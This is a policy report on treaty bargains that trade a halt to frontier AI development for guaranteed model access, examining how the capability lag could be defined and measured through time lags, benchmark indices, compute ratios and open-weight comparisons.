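# How far behind the frontier should guaranteed AI access be?

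## What is a capability lag, and why would states bargain over one?

A capability lag is the gap between the best AI models in existence and the models a given country can use. It can be measured in months, in points on a test, or by the difference in computing power behind two models. States would bargain over the lag under a family of proposed international agreements in which some states stop developing *frontier* AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and a state that continues promises them access in return. That promise will probably not cover the newest model on the day it exists, so the parties have to agree on how long a delay is acceptable.

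Suppose a mid-sized country signs such an agreement. It cancels its national training project and lets inspectors into its data centres in exchange for a promise of "frontier access". A year later, its ministries find that three models fit the phrase: one that only the leading developer's own staff use, a weaker one available to paying customers, and last year's model, which the other side's lawyers point out was at the frontier when the parties signed. A cyber-defence agency would get very different help from each, and the agreement doesn't specify which one it can demand.

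In this report, the *supplier* is the state that provides the models, or the developer under its jurisdiction, and the *recipient* is the state that gives up frontier development. An *access guarantee* is a binding promise that the recipient can use models of a stated capability.

### Models, releases and kinds of access

A developer *trains* a model by running huge amounts of text and other data through a neural network on thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the network's internal numbers until it performs well. The final numbers, called parameters or *weights*, are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model.

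A developer can release a model long after building it. Before release, the developer tests the model and decides what to sell, while its own staff may already be using it. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI launched GPT-5 but held back for months another model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Acharya and Delaney describe this case in *The Hidden AI Frontier*. So there are two frontiers. The *internal frontier* is the most capable model any developer has, released or not, and the *public frontier* is the most capable model that ordinary customers can use.

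*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes three ways customers can use a released model. They can use a finished application such as ChatGPT. They can connect their own software to the model on the developer's computers through an *API* (application programming interface). Or, if the developer publishes the weights, they can download the *open-weight model* and run it themselves. The important difference for a recipient is who holds the weights. A supplier that runs the model can slow it down, swap it for an older one or switch it off. It can do none of this once the weights are on the recipient's machines, and it cannot take them back if they turn out to be dangerous. It would therefore be surprising if a supplier handed over its newest model in that form.

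Discussions of lags also often refer to generations and benchmarks. A *generation* is a major new version of a developer's model, marked by the next number in the product line. Generations have no fixed length and the developer chooses the numbering, so "no more than one generation behind" is a weaker promise than it sounds. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring rule that testers use to compare models. The tasks might be mathematics problems or software repairs.

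### What each side gives and gets

A supplier could offer things other than access. Dennis and colleagues use the term *benefit sharing* for efforts to speed up international access to AI's economic and social benefits, and they divide the options into sharing the resources for developing AI (chips, data, talent, know-how), access to finished systems, and money. Sharing resources is awkward in a deal meant to keep the recipient from training frontier models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) makes advanced chips the inducement to join, but someone then has to check how the chips are used. Money is flexible, but it doesn't help if the supplier won't sell what the recipient wants to buy, which leaves access to the models as the remaining option.

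How much the recipient gives up depends on what it could have built. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, projected that the leading training run would cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from half a billion in 2025, on a computing cluster worth more than $20 billion. They doubt that any mid-sized economy could sustain such a programme alone. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, thinks such countries should stop trying. On that view, most recipients would give up little that they could have built themselves. But Abecassis and colleagues argue that a group of these countries could reach the frontier together by pooling chips, researchers and data. If they are right, a country that signs away frontier development gives up its place in that joint project, and with it an *outside option*, meaning what a party can get without the agreement.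 China, which already trains models not far behind the American ones, would give up much more.

In return, the recipient can use models it could not have made, without paying to develop them. Abecassis and colleagues describe states outside the frontier as choosing between dependency (buying foreign systems that the seller can degrade or withhold) and weakness (avoiding those systems and falling behind). An access guarantee is an attempt to make dependency tolerable. Leicht explains that model quality matters so much because a country's firms compete with foreign firms that have better tools, its regulators must handle large numbers of AI-written filings and legal challenges, and its defenders face attackers using stolen or near-frontier models. In each case, a model that is good by last year's standards may still be worse than the one the other side is using.

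The supplier's reasons are less obvious, since it is giving away part of an advantage. Dennis and colleagues list several. The supplier can offer access as a reward for adopting safety standards that a state would otherwise ignore. Sharing defensive tools can stop cyberattacks that would spread across borders. The supplier can also use access to build a coalition, for instance in support of its export controls. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, on how middle powers can maintain their position adds a commercial motive, which is that a bigger market brings AI companies more customers and higher prices.

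The motive that best fits this bargain is to reduce the number of states racing. States race partly because losing looks disastrous. If the leader credibly promises the losers a share of what it builds, losing is less bad, and a state with poor odds may do better by cutting its own programme and taking the share. Dennis and colleagues also report the opposite possibility, based on a model of AI competition by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe in which sharing technology narrows the gap between leader and follower. This raises the follower's chance of winning and may tempt it to join a race it would otherwise have stayed out of. Which of these happens seems to depend on whether the recipient has really stopped racing. If inspectors can confirm that it has no frontier programme, a newer model does little to help it win. If they can't, the supplier has a reason to keep the lag long in case the recipient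 has a secret programme.

The precedent for this bargain is the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, under which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and were to share in peaceful nuclear technology. ICT4Peace (2026) draws the comparison and argues that no binding regime on extreme AI risks will win broad support unless access is part of the same bargain. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, adds that states accepted intrusive inspections because they believed nuclear war was an unacceptable danger; if they are less convinced of AI risk, they will presumably accept less inspection. The comparison fails on the question of lag, because an AI model's value depends partly on what other people's models can do. A power reactor produces the same electricity whatever anyone builds later, so a nuclear supplier could keep its side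 of the deal with equipment some years old.

### Why a friendly supplier would still be late

The usual causes of delay don't require bad faith. One is security review. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in June 2026 restrictions over security concerns kept two of Anthropic's models, Fable and Mythos, off the market for nearly three weeks, and that OpenAI postponed a release after consulting the government. Another is early access for selected partners. FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* says that an American executive order of the same year provides for "trusted partners" who get frontier models early. Everyone else, possibly including allies, is then behind by design.

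Limited computing power is another reason a supplier might restrict access. Every answer from a model uses time on scarce chips, which the supplier may prefer to spend on its own training runs or its own citizens. Leicht observes that nobody can stockpile AI capability, so the recipient cannot prepare by building up reserves, as it could with oil.

Suppliers may also delay access to limit misuse. Dennis and colleagues warn that wider access increases the number of people who could use a model for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and they suggest that developers begin with controlled access. A cautious supplier would therefore start with a few users and add others as it gains confidence. Delay can also preserve an advantage. A company with a uniquely strong model may earn more by keeping it to itself for a while, and a government may think the same way. Chicago Policy Review's *America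 Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* argues that once a country faces a rival of similar strength, relative gains matter more and the country has more to lose by spreading the technology.

These causes would produce lags of different lengths. A review ends when the reviewers finish and a chip shortage eases when supply catches up with demand, but the wish to stay ahead has no natural end, and it is strongest for the models a recipient would most like to have. Leicht notes that oil exporters have always been able to cite constraints beyond a contract's scope. A recipient waiting for a model will similarly find it hard to tell which cause is behind the delay, or whether a safety review is genuine or an excuse. A stated maximum lag partly solves this problem, because a supplier that misses the date is in breach whatever its reason.

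### What a promise without a number is worth

Ordinary commercial access is no substitute for a guarantee. Leicht describes developers as young companies that still experiment with their prices and with which models they offer, under terms that foreign customers can rarely enforce. Allies have had no firmer arrangement between governments either. Europe came to rely on American technology through decades of trade, investment and security ties, and Chicago Policy Review stresses that no single agreement established this reliance. The informal arrangement was good enough while suppliers wanted to sell to everyone.

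A vague guarantee may be worse than none. Dennis and colleagues point out that a recipient that has planned around promised benefits is more exposed if the supplier withdraws them than if it had never counted on them. Under this bargain, the exposure would grow every year as the recipient's researchers moved abroad and its chips aged. By the time the two sides disagreed over the meaning of "frontier", the recipient's threat to go back to building its own models might no longer be credible.

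Even so, no published treaty proposal appears to specify how many months or generations behind the frontier a recipient may be, and probably no signed agreement does either. The closest published proposal to this bargain is the draft treaty in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). This working note proposes a single international project, led by the United States, to build AI that can do nearly all economically useful work. Countries outside the project count as "in good standing" if they verifiably do not train models with more than 10^27 computational operations without the project's permission. They receive a share of the profits, promises to respect their sovereignty, and "cheap restricted API access".

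The draft treaty gives non-member countries in good standing the right to buy access only to models that the project has chosen to open, so the project could open none for five years without breaking any promise about access. Deploying a model is a major decision that needs two thirds of the votes, and the United States holds 52 percent, so it could block any deployment alone. The draft lists influence over the project's decisions as a benefit for members.

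Other proposals specify which frontier they mean. The Forethought essay on middle powers recommends that they insist on the same commercial terms as American companies. Those terms would mean no lag behind the public frontier, but they would not limit the lag behind the internal one. *Sharing the AI Windfall* goes further and suggests that the United States give allies monitored access to private, cutting-edge models in exchange for steps against the spread of weaponised AI. According to a critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026), the AI Futures Project's plan for a deal between the United States and China recommends limiting the gap between what developers use internally and what they release. The critique mentions no figure for the limit.

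Where this literature gives figures in months, they measure something other than the lag in guaranteed access. Finke recommends requiring states to give four months' notice before leaving an agreement, based on how long the fastest builders have taken to put up a frontier data centre. Finke also assumes that American models lead Chinese ones by seven months.

Some proposals would make the question less pressing by halting progress at the frontier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would bar the creation of more capable general models while allowing safe, narrow ones. If the best model stops improving, a recipient a year behind catches up in a year. Finke's agreement only caps the computing power used for training, and Finke expects better data and algorithms to keep improving models under the cap, so a recipient with a fixed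 lag would stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted.

Stating the lag as a number lets both sides see when a promise has failed, provided they also agree which frontier the lag is measured from, on what date, and by whose test. The number would not make a supplier keep the promise. Rich countries have long had a United Nations target of giving 0.7 percent of national income in foreign aid, but Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 exceeded it in 2023.

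## How is the lag measured?

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight model V4 Pro in April 2026. The model was two or eight months behind the American frontier, depending on who tested it. An access guarantee that states its lag as a number would face the same disagreement, whether the parties measure the lag in months, test points or computing power. They could also count product generations, but that would be a bad idea.

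### Time, points and compute

The *time lag* is the simplest of these:

time lag = D − T

The lag is D − T, where D is the date the recipient gets a model and T is the date a frontier model first reached the same level. If a ministry gets a model in December that performs as well as the best model did in June, the lag is six months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses this formula for open-weight models and takes T to be the earliest date on which any proprietary model scored at least as high.

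To calculate a time lag, the parties need the date each frontier model appeared and a test that ranks models. A supplier could cheat by using a later date. If a developer finishes a model in January and sells it from June, counting from June takes five months off the lag, and the recipient may never learn that the model was finished in January. A supplier could also let the lag grow by delivering rarely. Suppose it delivers a model on 1 January that matches the frontier of the previous July, then sends nothing for a year. The lag is six months on delivery day and eighteen months by 31 December, although every delivery met the limit. A contract can prevent this by applying the formula every day, with that day's date as D.

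The *score gap* compares two models on one date:

score gap = (score of the best frontier model) − (score of the recipient's best model)

Both models have to take the same tests, and a point has to represent roughly the same improvement all along the scale. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI has this second property. One degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature, but one more point on an AI benchmark may be a trivial improvement or a huge one. This objection matters much less for the time lag, which depends only on which model is better and not on how much better it is.

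Suppliers can shrink a score gap by training the supplied model specifically for the tests, which raises its score more than its usefulness, or by leaving their best model untested, which lowers the top score.

A ratio of *effective compute* looks at what went into the models:

compute ratio = (A × C for the frontier model) ÷ (A × C for the recipient's model)

C is the number of operations a developer used for training. A is how many times as efficient its algorithms are as those of a reference year. A developer that uses 10^26 operations with algorithms four times as efficient as the reference has 4 × 10^26 operations of effective compute, because someone using the reference algorithms would need that many to get an equally capable model. To calculate the ratio, the parties need the developers' training records, which are usually secret, and an estimate of A, which is hard to get even with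 the records.

### How test results become one scale

Time lags and score gaps both depend on somebody having put the models on a common scale. The usual method is *item response theory*, which comes from educational testing, where examiners want to compare students who answered questions of different difficulty. CAISI, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, treats AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the exam questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

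p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

This is the *logistic* function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model succeeds half the time. As ability rises above difficulty, the chance of success approaches 1 but never reaches it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results showing which tasks each model solved.

Under this formula, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are e^(θ − δ). If two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities. CAISI scales ability so that each additional 200 points triples the odds.

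In CAISI's results, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800. The 460-point difference is 2.3 steps of 200, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task should be 3^2.3, or about 12.5, times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 percent of the time. If V4 Pro solves it 10 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 58 percent of the time.

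That "any given task" is a strong assumption. CAISI used the simplest version of the theory, which gives each model a single ability number, but the actual gap between the models varies by task. GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro both scored 96 percent on problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, but on a set of hard cybersecurity challenges GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent and V4 Pro 32 percent. The lag would therefore be hardly noticeable to a recipient that wants help with mathematics homework but immediately obvious to a cyber-defence agency.

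### Two months or eight

DeepSeek published its own test results with V4 Pro. On the benchmarks the company chose, the model was about as capable as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4, which were both around two months old. CAISI tested the model on nine benchmarks in five fields and found that it performed like GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

The choice of tests accounts for most of the difference. V4 Pro did nearly as well as GPT-5.5 on several well-known public benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond, a set of science questions, where it scored 90 percent against 96. It fell well behind on the two tests that CAISI describes as held out, meaning that developers could not have trained on them. It scored 46 percent against 79 on ARC-AGI-2, a semi-private set of abstract puzzles, and 44 against 78 on PortBench, CAISI's own test of rewriting software tools in a different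 programming language. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that open-weight models like V4 Pro tend to do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising public scores.

Critics have objected to CAISI's figure. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI, as a government body, probably has a political agenda. It also points out that CAISI's chart shows the gap between the two countries widening, while an independent index from the testing company Artificial Analysis shows it roughly steady. Using the company's index, yaroslavvb puts V4 Pro level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and only 2.2 months behind, a much smaller lag than CAISI's figure.

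CAISI took some precautions against bias. It committed to its benchmarks before it had the results, ran V4 Pro with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's own score on GPQA-Diamond to rule out a faulty setup. These steps make it unlikely that CAISI ran the model in a way that lowered its scores or dropped tests on which it did well. But the nine benchmarks may still not have been a fair selection, and the five fields may not have deserved the equal weight CAISI gave them. Outsiders can't check PortBench, since it isn't public and CAISI had not yet published a full description. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's cybersecurity score from only some of the tasks.

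Epoch's index supports the longer figure. It uses a different and much larger set of benchmarks, and it also puts V4 Pro just below GPT-5. Eight months is therefore probably more accurate for general use, though Artificial Analysis is also independent and its lower figure is hard to dismiss. Under an access guarantee, the supplier would cite two months and the recipient eight. Keeping the tests private would stop the supplier from training models specifically to pass them, but the recipient would then have to trust whoever wrote the tests.

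### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is the scale behind most of the lag figures that people quote in points. Epoch AI builds it with item response theory as well, but works from a model's score on a whole benchmark instead of its result on each task:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^−α(C − B))

C is the model's capability, which is its ECI, and B is the benchmark's difficulty. The extra term α is the benchmark's *slope*, which determines how sharply scores rise as models improve. The same gain in ECI can therefore raise scores by different amounts on equally difficult benchmarks. In Epoch's example, WeirdML and ARC-AGI are equally difficult, but ARC-AGI has a steeper slope. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI.

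Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using only the benchmark scores. The estimates currently cover 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Models don't all have to take every test, because overlapping results link them, but each needs at least four benchmark scores that are not close to zero or perfect. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Only differences between models are meaningful on this scale.

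Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise for particular benchmarks and may publish only their best results, which would matter to anyone drafting a contract around the index. It limits selective reporting by running some tests itself and collecting others from independent leaderboards.

Epoch also uses a model's highest score on each benchmark across all settings, including how long the model may reason before it answers. GPT-5.5 therefore has the same ECI, about 158, whether a customer runs it at the highest reasoning effort or with reasoning switched off. A supplier could deliver a model with a score of 158 but limit the reasoning that produced that score.

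Epoch AI also refits the whole index every time it adds models and benchmarks, which changes old scores. In the data it used for an analysis of January to May 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 was 7.8 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro. In its September data, the gap was 10.7 points. A guarantee that the gap would be at most nine points would have been met in the first dataset and broken in the second, although neither model had changed. The parties could agree to use one fixed version of the index, but it would become less useful once models scored close to 100 percent on its benchmarks, because their scores would then barely differ.

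A single score can also hide a gap in the field a recipient cares about. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the overall index, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. On software engineering, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. A recipient with access to Astra would have been at the frontier overall but three points behind it in software engineering.

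### Why months and points disagree

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of early 2026 were on average four months and eight points behind the best closed ones. These figures seem inconsistent, because Epoch also found that the frontier has been rising by about 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points take nearly seven months. Epoch illustrates eight points with the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

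Most of the discrepancy comes from a generous rule for what counts as catching up. For each day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model and finds the latest date on which the frontier was not significantly better. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from resampled data and counts the open model as equal if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of the recalculations. An open model can therefore count as equal to a frontier model even when it is probably worse. If Epoch required the open model's central score to be higher, the average lag would be six months.

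The remaining difference probably arises because the frontier moves in steps rather than smoothly. Two open-weight models from April 2026 show how much this matters. The scores and dates below come from Epoch's September data, and the lags follow from the formulas above.

| | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 7 April 2026 | 24 April 2026 |
| ECI | 150.9 | 149.2 |
| First frontier model at that level | Gemini 3 Pro, 18 November 2025 | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 |
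| Time lag | 4.6 months | 8.5 months |
| Best model on the release date | GPT-5.4 Pro, 158.6 | GPT-5.5 Pro, 161.7 |
| Score gap | 7.7 points | 12.5 points |
| Score gap converted at 14 points a year | 6.6 months | 10.7 months |

GLM-5.1 scored only 1.6 points higher than V4 Pro, but its time lag is little more than half as long. The frontier stayed at about 150 from August to November 2025, and V4 Pro scored just below that level while GLM-5.1 scored just above it. As a result, a score difference smaller than the uncertainty in either score produced a difference of months in time lag. The 90 percent interval for V4 Pro's score runs from 147.5 to 151.2, and its time lag would be more than ten months at the bottom of that range and about five at the top.

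The score gap also jumps, but at different times from the time lag. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on 23 April, one day before V4 Pro came out, and raised the frontier by 3.2 points. Everyone on an older model fell 3.2 points further behind that day, while their time lag grew by only one day. A limit in points would therefore put a supplier in breach as soon as its developers released a better model, while a limit in months would give it time to respond.

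Even a correct time lag can mislead about how far a model is from the frontier. yaroslavvb warns that the formula gives the gap at one level of capability. In June 2026 the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51 points on Artificial Analysis's index, matching a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model by then had 60.

### One generation behind

Counting generations seems to avoid all this arithmetic, since anyone can read a version number:

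generations behind = (frontier model's version number) − (supplied model's version number)

Version numbers follow capability only loosely. In Epoch AI's September data, GPT-5.1 scored slightly lower than GPT-5, while GPT-5.5 scored almost nine points higher than GPT-5. A recipient entitled to the current generation could therefore have been given GPT-5 and been almost nine points behind GPT-5.5. The move from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra added only four points by Lee's figures, so a recipient entitled to the previous generation would have been four points behind.

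Models with the same version number can also differ widely in capability. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and a faster version, GPT-5.5 Instant, twelve days later. GPT-5.5 scored 158.7, while GPT-5.5 Instant scored 143.6, a level the frontier had passed in March 2025. A supplier that provided GPT-5.5 Instant could truthfully say that the recipient had a current-generation model, even though the model was thirteen months behind the frontier.

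A model can also improve without changing its name. DeepSeek released a new build of V4 Pro in August 2026 that scored 155.2, six points more than the April build. Either build would satisfy a treaty that named "V4 Pro". A supplier that wanted to keep its recipients further behind could make each generation last longer.

### What acceleration does to a fixed lag

Dates are harder to manipulate than version names, but a month doesn't represent a fixed amount of capability either. The first *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by 6 points a year before then and by 14 points a year afterward. A six-month lag therefore meant a gap of about three points before the change and seven after it. A recipient that agreed to a six-month lag in early 2024 would have seen its disadvantage more than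 double, even though the supplier kept to the agreement.

The effect is easier to picture in terms of the work that models can do. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the length of task that the model completes half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has an even chance at a job that would take an expert two hours. If horizons double every d months, a lag of L months leaves the recipient's model behind by a factor of

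difference in task length = 2^(L / d)

*METR Time Horizons* recounts METR's earlier estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months. It calculates from METR's 2026 update that they have been growing about tenfold a year, or doubling about every 3.6 months. At the older rate, a six-month lag means that the frontier model can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as the recipient's model can. At the newer rate, the factor is 3.2. For a one-year lag, the factor rises from 3.3 to about ten. To keep the difference at the original factor of 1.8, the parties would have had to cut the lag from six months to about three.

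*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. A systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time, which is all that the formula uses, changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. A 10 percent error in the 3.6-month doubling time would put the six-month difference between 2.9-fold and 3.6-fold. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks. If they were, the doubling time itself could be off.

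The choice of tasks also affects the estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228, its estimates for individual models changed, mainly because of the new mix and random variation between runs. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's results with data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's work, and finds that at an 80 percent success rate the extrapolations are 33 and 41 times too long. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. If this is right, a six-month lag sets a recipient back less in ordinary office work than a factor of 3.2 suggests. For software that is easy to check, the effect would be closer to METR's figure.

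Progress may not keep this pace. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that it would slow in 2026 or 2027, once developers were already spending a large share of their computing power on the newer training methods. The evidence so far suggests that it hasn't slowed. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on skills relevant to AI research and, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported rapid improvement as late as November. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment, which concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research. Outsiders can't examine the case in full, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR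 had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

An agreement might last ten years, and nobody can forecast the doubling time that far ahead. A negotiator who fixes the lag in months is therefore relying on a guess about the doubling time.

### The trouble with counting compute

Effective compute looks attractive because nobody can train a model to score well on it, as they can with a test. It also suits this kind of agreement, since inspectors may already be counting operations to confirm that the recipient has no frontier programme. The difficulty is the multiplier A, which researchers estimate by measuring how much less computation a newer model needed to reach an older model's level.

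Epoch AI lists estimates of training compute next to its scores, which allows a rough calculation of how quickly algorithms improve. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126 and took about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored 133 and took about 3.3 × 10^24. A better score with less than a sixth of the computation 21 months later implies that algorithms became at least 2.8 times as efficient each year.

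A later pair of models gives a very different rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used about 3.3 × 10^25 operations and scored 142 in February 2025. By December, DeepSeek-V3.2 had beaten that score with 4.2 × 10^24, so the computation needed for a given score fell roughly fifteenfold a year. Two pairs can't establish a trend, and some of the second gain may come from DeepSeek learning from other companies' models instead of from better algorithms. Still, if a recipient gets a year-old model that used as much computation as today's best, the frontier has either 2.8 or fifteen times as much effective compute, depending on which rate the parties believe.

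The raw operation counts are uncertain too. Epoch marks its figures for some of the most important models as speculative, including 5 × 10^26 operations for xAI's Grok 4 and 6.6 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-5. If those figures are even roughly right, GPT-5 scored higher than Grok 4 with about an eighth of the computation, and it came out within a month of Grok 4's release.

Differences like this have become more likely because developers now get much of their improvement after *pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They then use *reinforcement learning*, in which the model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. The result depends heavily on how good the problems are and how reliably a computer can check the answers, and an operation count doesn't measure either. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated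 in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is easy, and cautions that it may not extend to other work. Two models with equal effective compute may therefore have very different strengths.

Treating A as a single number is also a problem. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, raises the possibility that much algorithmic progress depends on scale, so that some improvements only become available in very large training runs. In that case, a new method might multiply the effective compute of a developer with a giant cluster but do almost nothing for a developer with a smaller one, and no single multiplier would be right for both.

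A supplier could exploit this without lying. Reinforcement learning can add a lot of capability for comparatively few operations, so a supplier could skip most of the reinforcement learning and deliver a model trained with nearly as many operations as its best one. The recipient would get its promised share of the compute, but the model would be much worse at programming.

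## How far behind are open-weight models?

A recipient can use open-weight models without any supplier's permission. If the best open-weight model is five months behind the frontier and a treaty promises models nine months behind, the treaty adds almost nothing to what the recipient can do. To be worth much, a guarantee has to offer models closer to the frontier than open-weight ones, but independent estimates of the open-weight lag range from about six weeks to ten months.

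A recipient without large data centres is further behind than these estimates suggest, because the best open-weight models are huge. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and won't run on an office computer. In August 2025 researchers at Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the frontier within a year or less, according to the organisation's *Open-weight models* page.

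### Three months, then four

Epoch AI has measured the general lag twice using its capabilities index. The first estimate covers January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI drew one line through the best closed scores over time and another through the best open-weight scores, then averaged how much later the open-weight line reached the same scores. The average lag was about three months (3.5 before rounding), with a 90 percent interval from 1.1 to 5.3 months. The lag varied widely over the period. DeepSeek-V2 caught up with GPT-4 after about 14 months, but Llama 3.1 405B, released by Meta in July 2024, was level with the best closed model until OpenAI's o1-mini came out that September.

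The second estimate, for January to May 2026, is the four-month average discussed earlier. Epoch AI describes this gap as slightly larger than the first, but that is weak evidence that the gap is widening, because four months is well inside the first estimate's interval and the two methods count differently. The first method averages over levels of capability, counting each level once, when an open-weight model reaches it, while the second averages over days and so also counts the waits between releases. The second method is closer to what a recipient would experience. Mozilla also estimated a four-month gap in a report, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

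### One model, six lags

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and two governments tested it within weeks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers nine benchmarks in four fields. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only hacking skills, which AISI tested with 70 short tasks and a long simulated attack. The table compares their results with Z.ai's own claim and the Artificial Analysis figure from the previous section.

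| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at about the same level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai's own coding tests | Between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 | 3 weeks to 2 months |
| Artificial Analysis's index | A model from early March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| 70 short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's cyber benchmarks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI's benchmarks in all four fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
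| 32-step network attack | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

Since the model is the same in every row, the differences must come from how it was tested. One cause is whether the developer could see the test. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of bugs from real software projects, GLM-5.2 scored 75 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On CAISI's private PortBench, they scored 42 and 78. GLM-5.2 did no better on PortBench than DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was two months older.

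A comparison of 17 benchmarks from 2026 found the same split on a larger scale. For each benchmark, the researchers set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart. They measured how long after the first closed model passed each threshold the first open-weight model did, which gave them about 110 delays. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones.

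Training aimed at public tests would explain the split, but the private figure may also be somewhat too high. Testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's scores. OpenAI also had access to material from FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could have raised the closed models' scores. All the comparison's reasoning benchmarks were private, so part of the split may reflect the subject matter rather than the secrecy.

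Despite these problems, the private figure is probably the better guide for a ministry. The ministry's old software and unusual paperwork aren't on any public benchmark, so no developer has trained a model to handle them. The researchers who made the comparison speculate that the gap on real work is even wider.

The results also depend on how the testers ran the models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, using the compressed version that Z.ai seems to offer customers, and reproduced some of the developer's published scores, as it had with V4 Pro. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a special prompt that Z.ai had supplied. AISI didn't tune its setup for the open-weight models and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

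CAISI tested the closed models with their system-level safeguards switched off, to measure their full capability. Ordinary customers get versions that block some of the tested tasks, whereas anyone with a model's weights can remove its refusals. For a cyber-defence agency, the practical gap between a downloaded model and a normal subscription may therefore be smaller than CAISI's scores imply, unless the access guarantee covers the unrestricted version.

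### Short tasks and long attacks

AISI's 70 short tasks range from problems a data analyst might solve to ones that require ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, then four months old, at all four levels of difficulty.

The long test, The Last Ones, is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4 Pro fared worse. It was five months behind on the short tasks, but on the network it did less well than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

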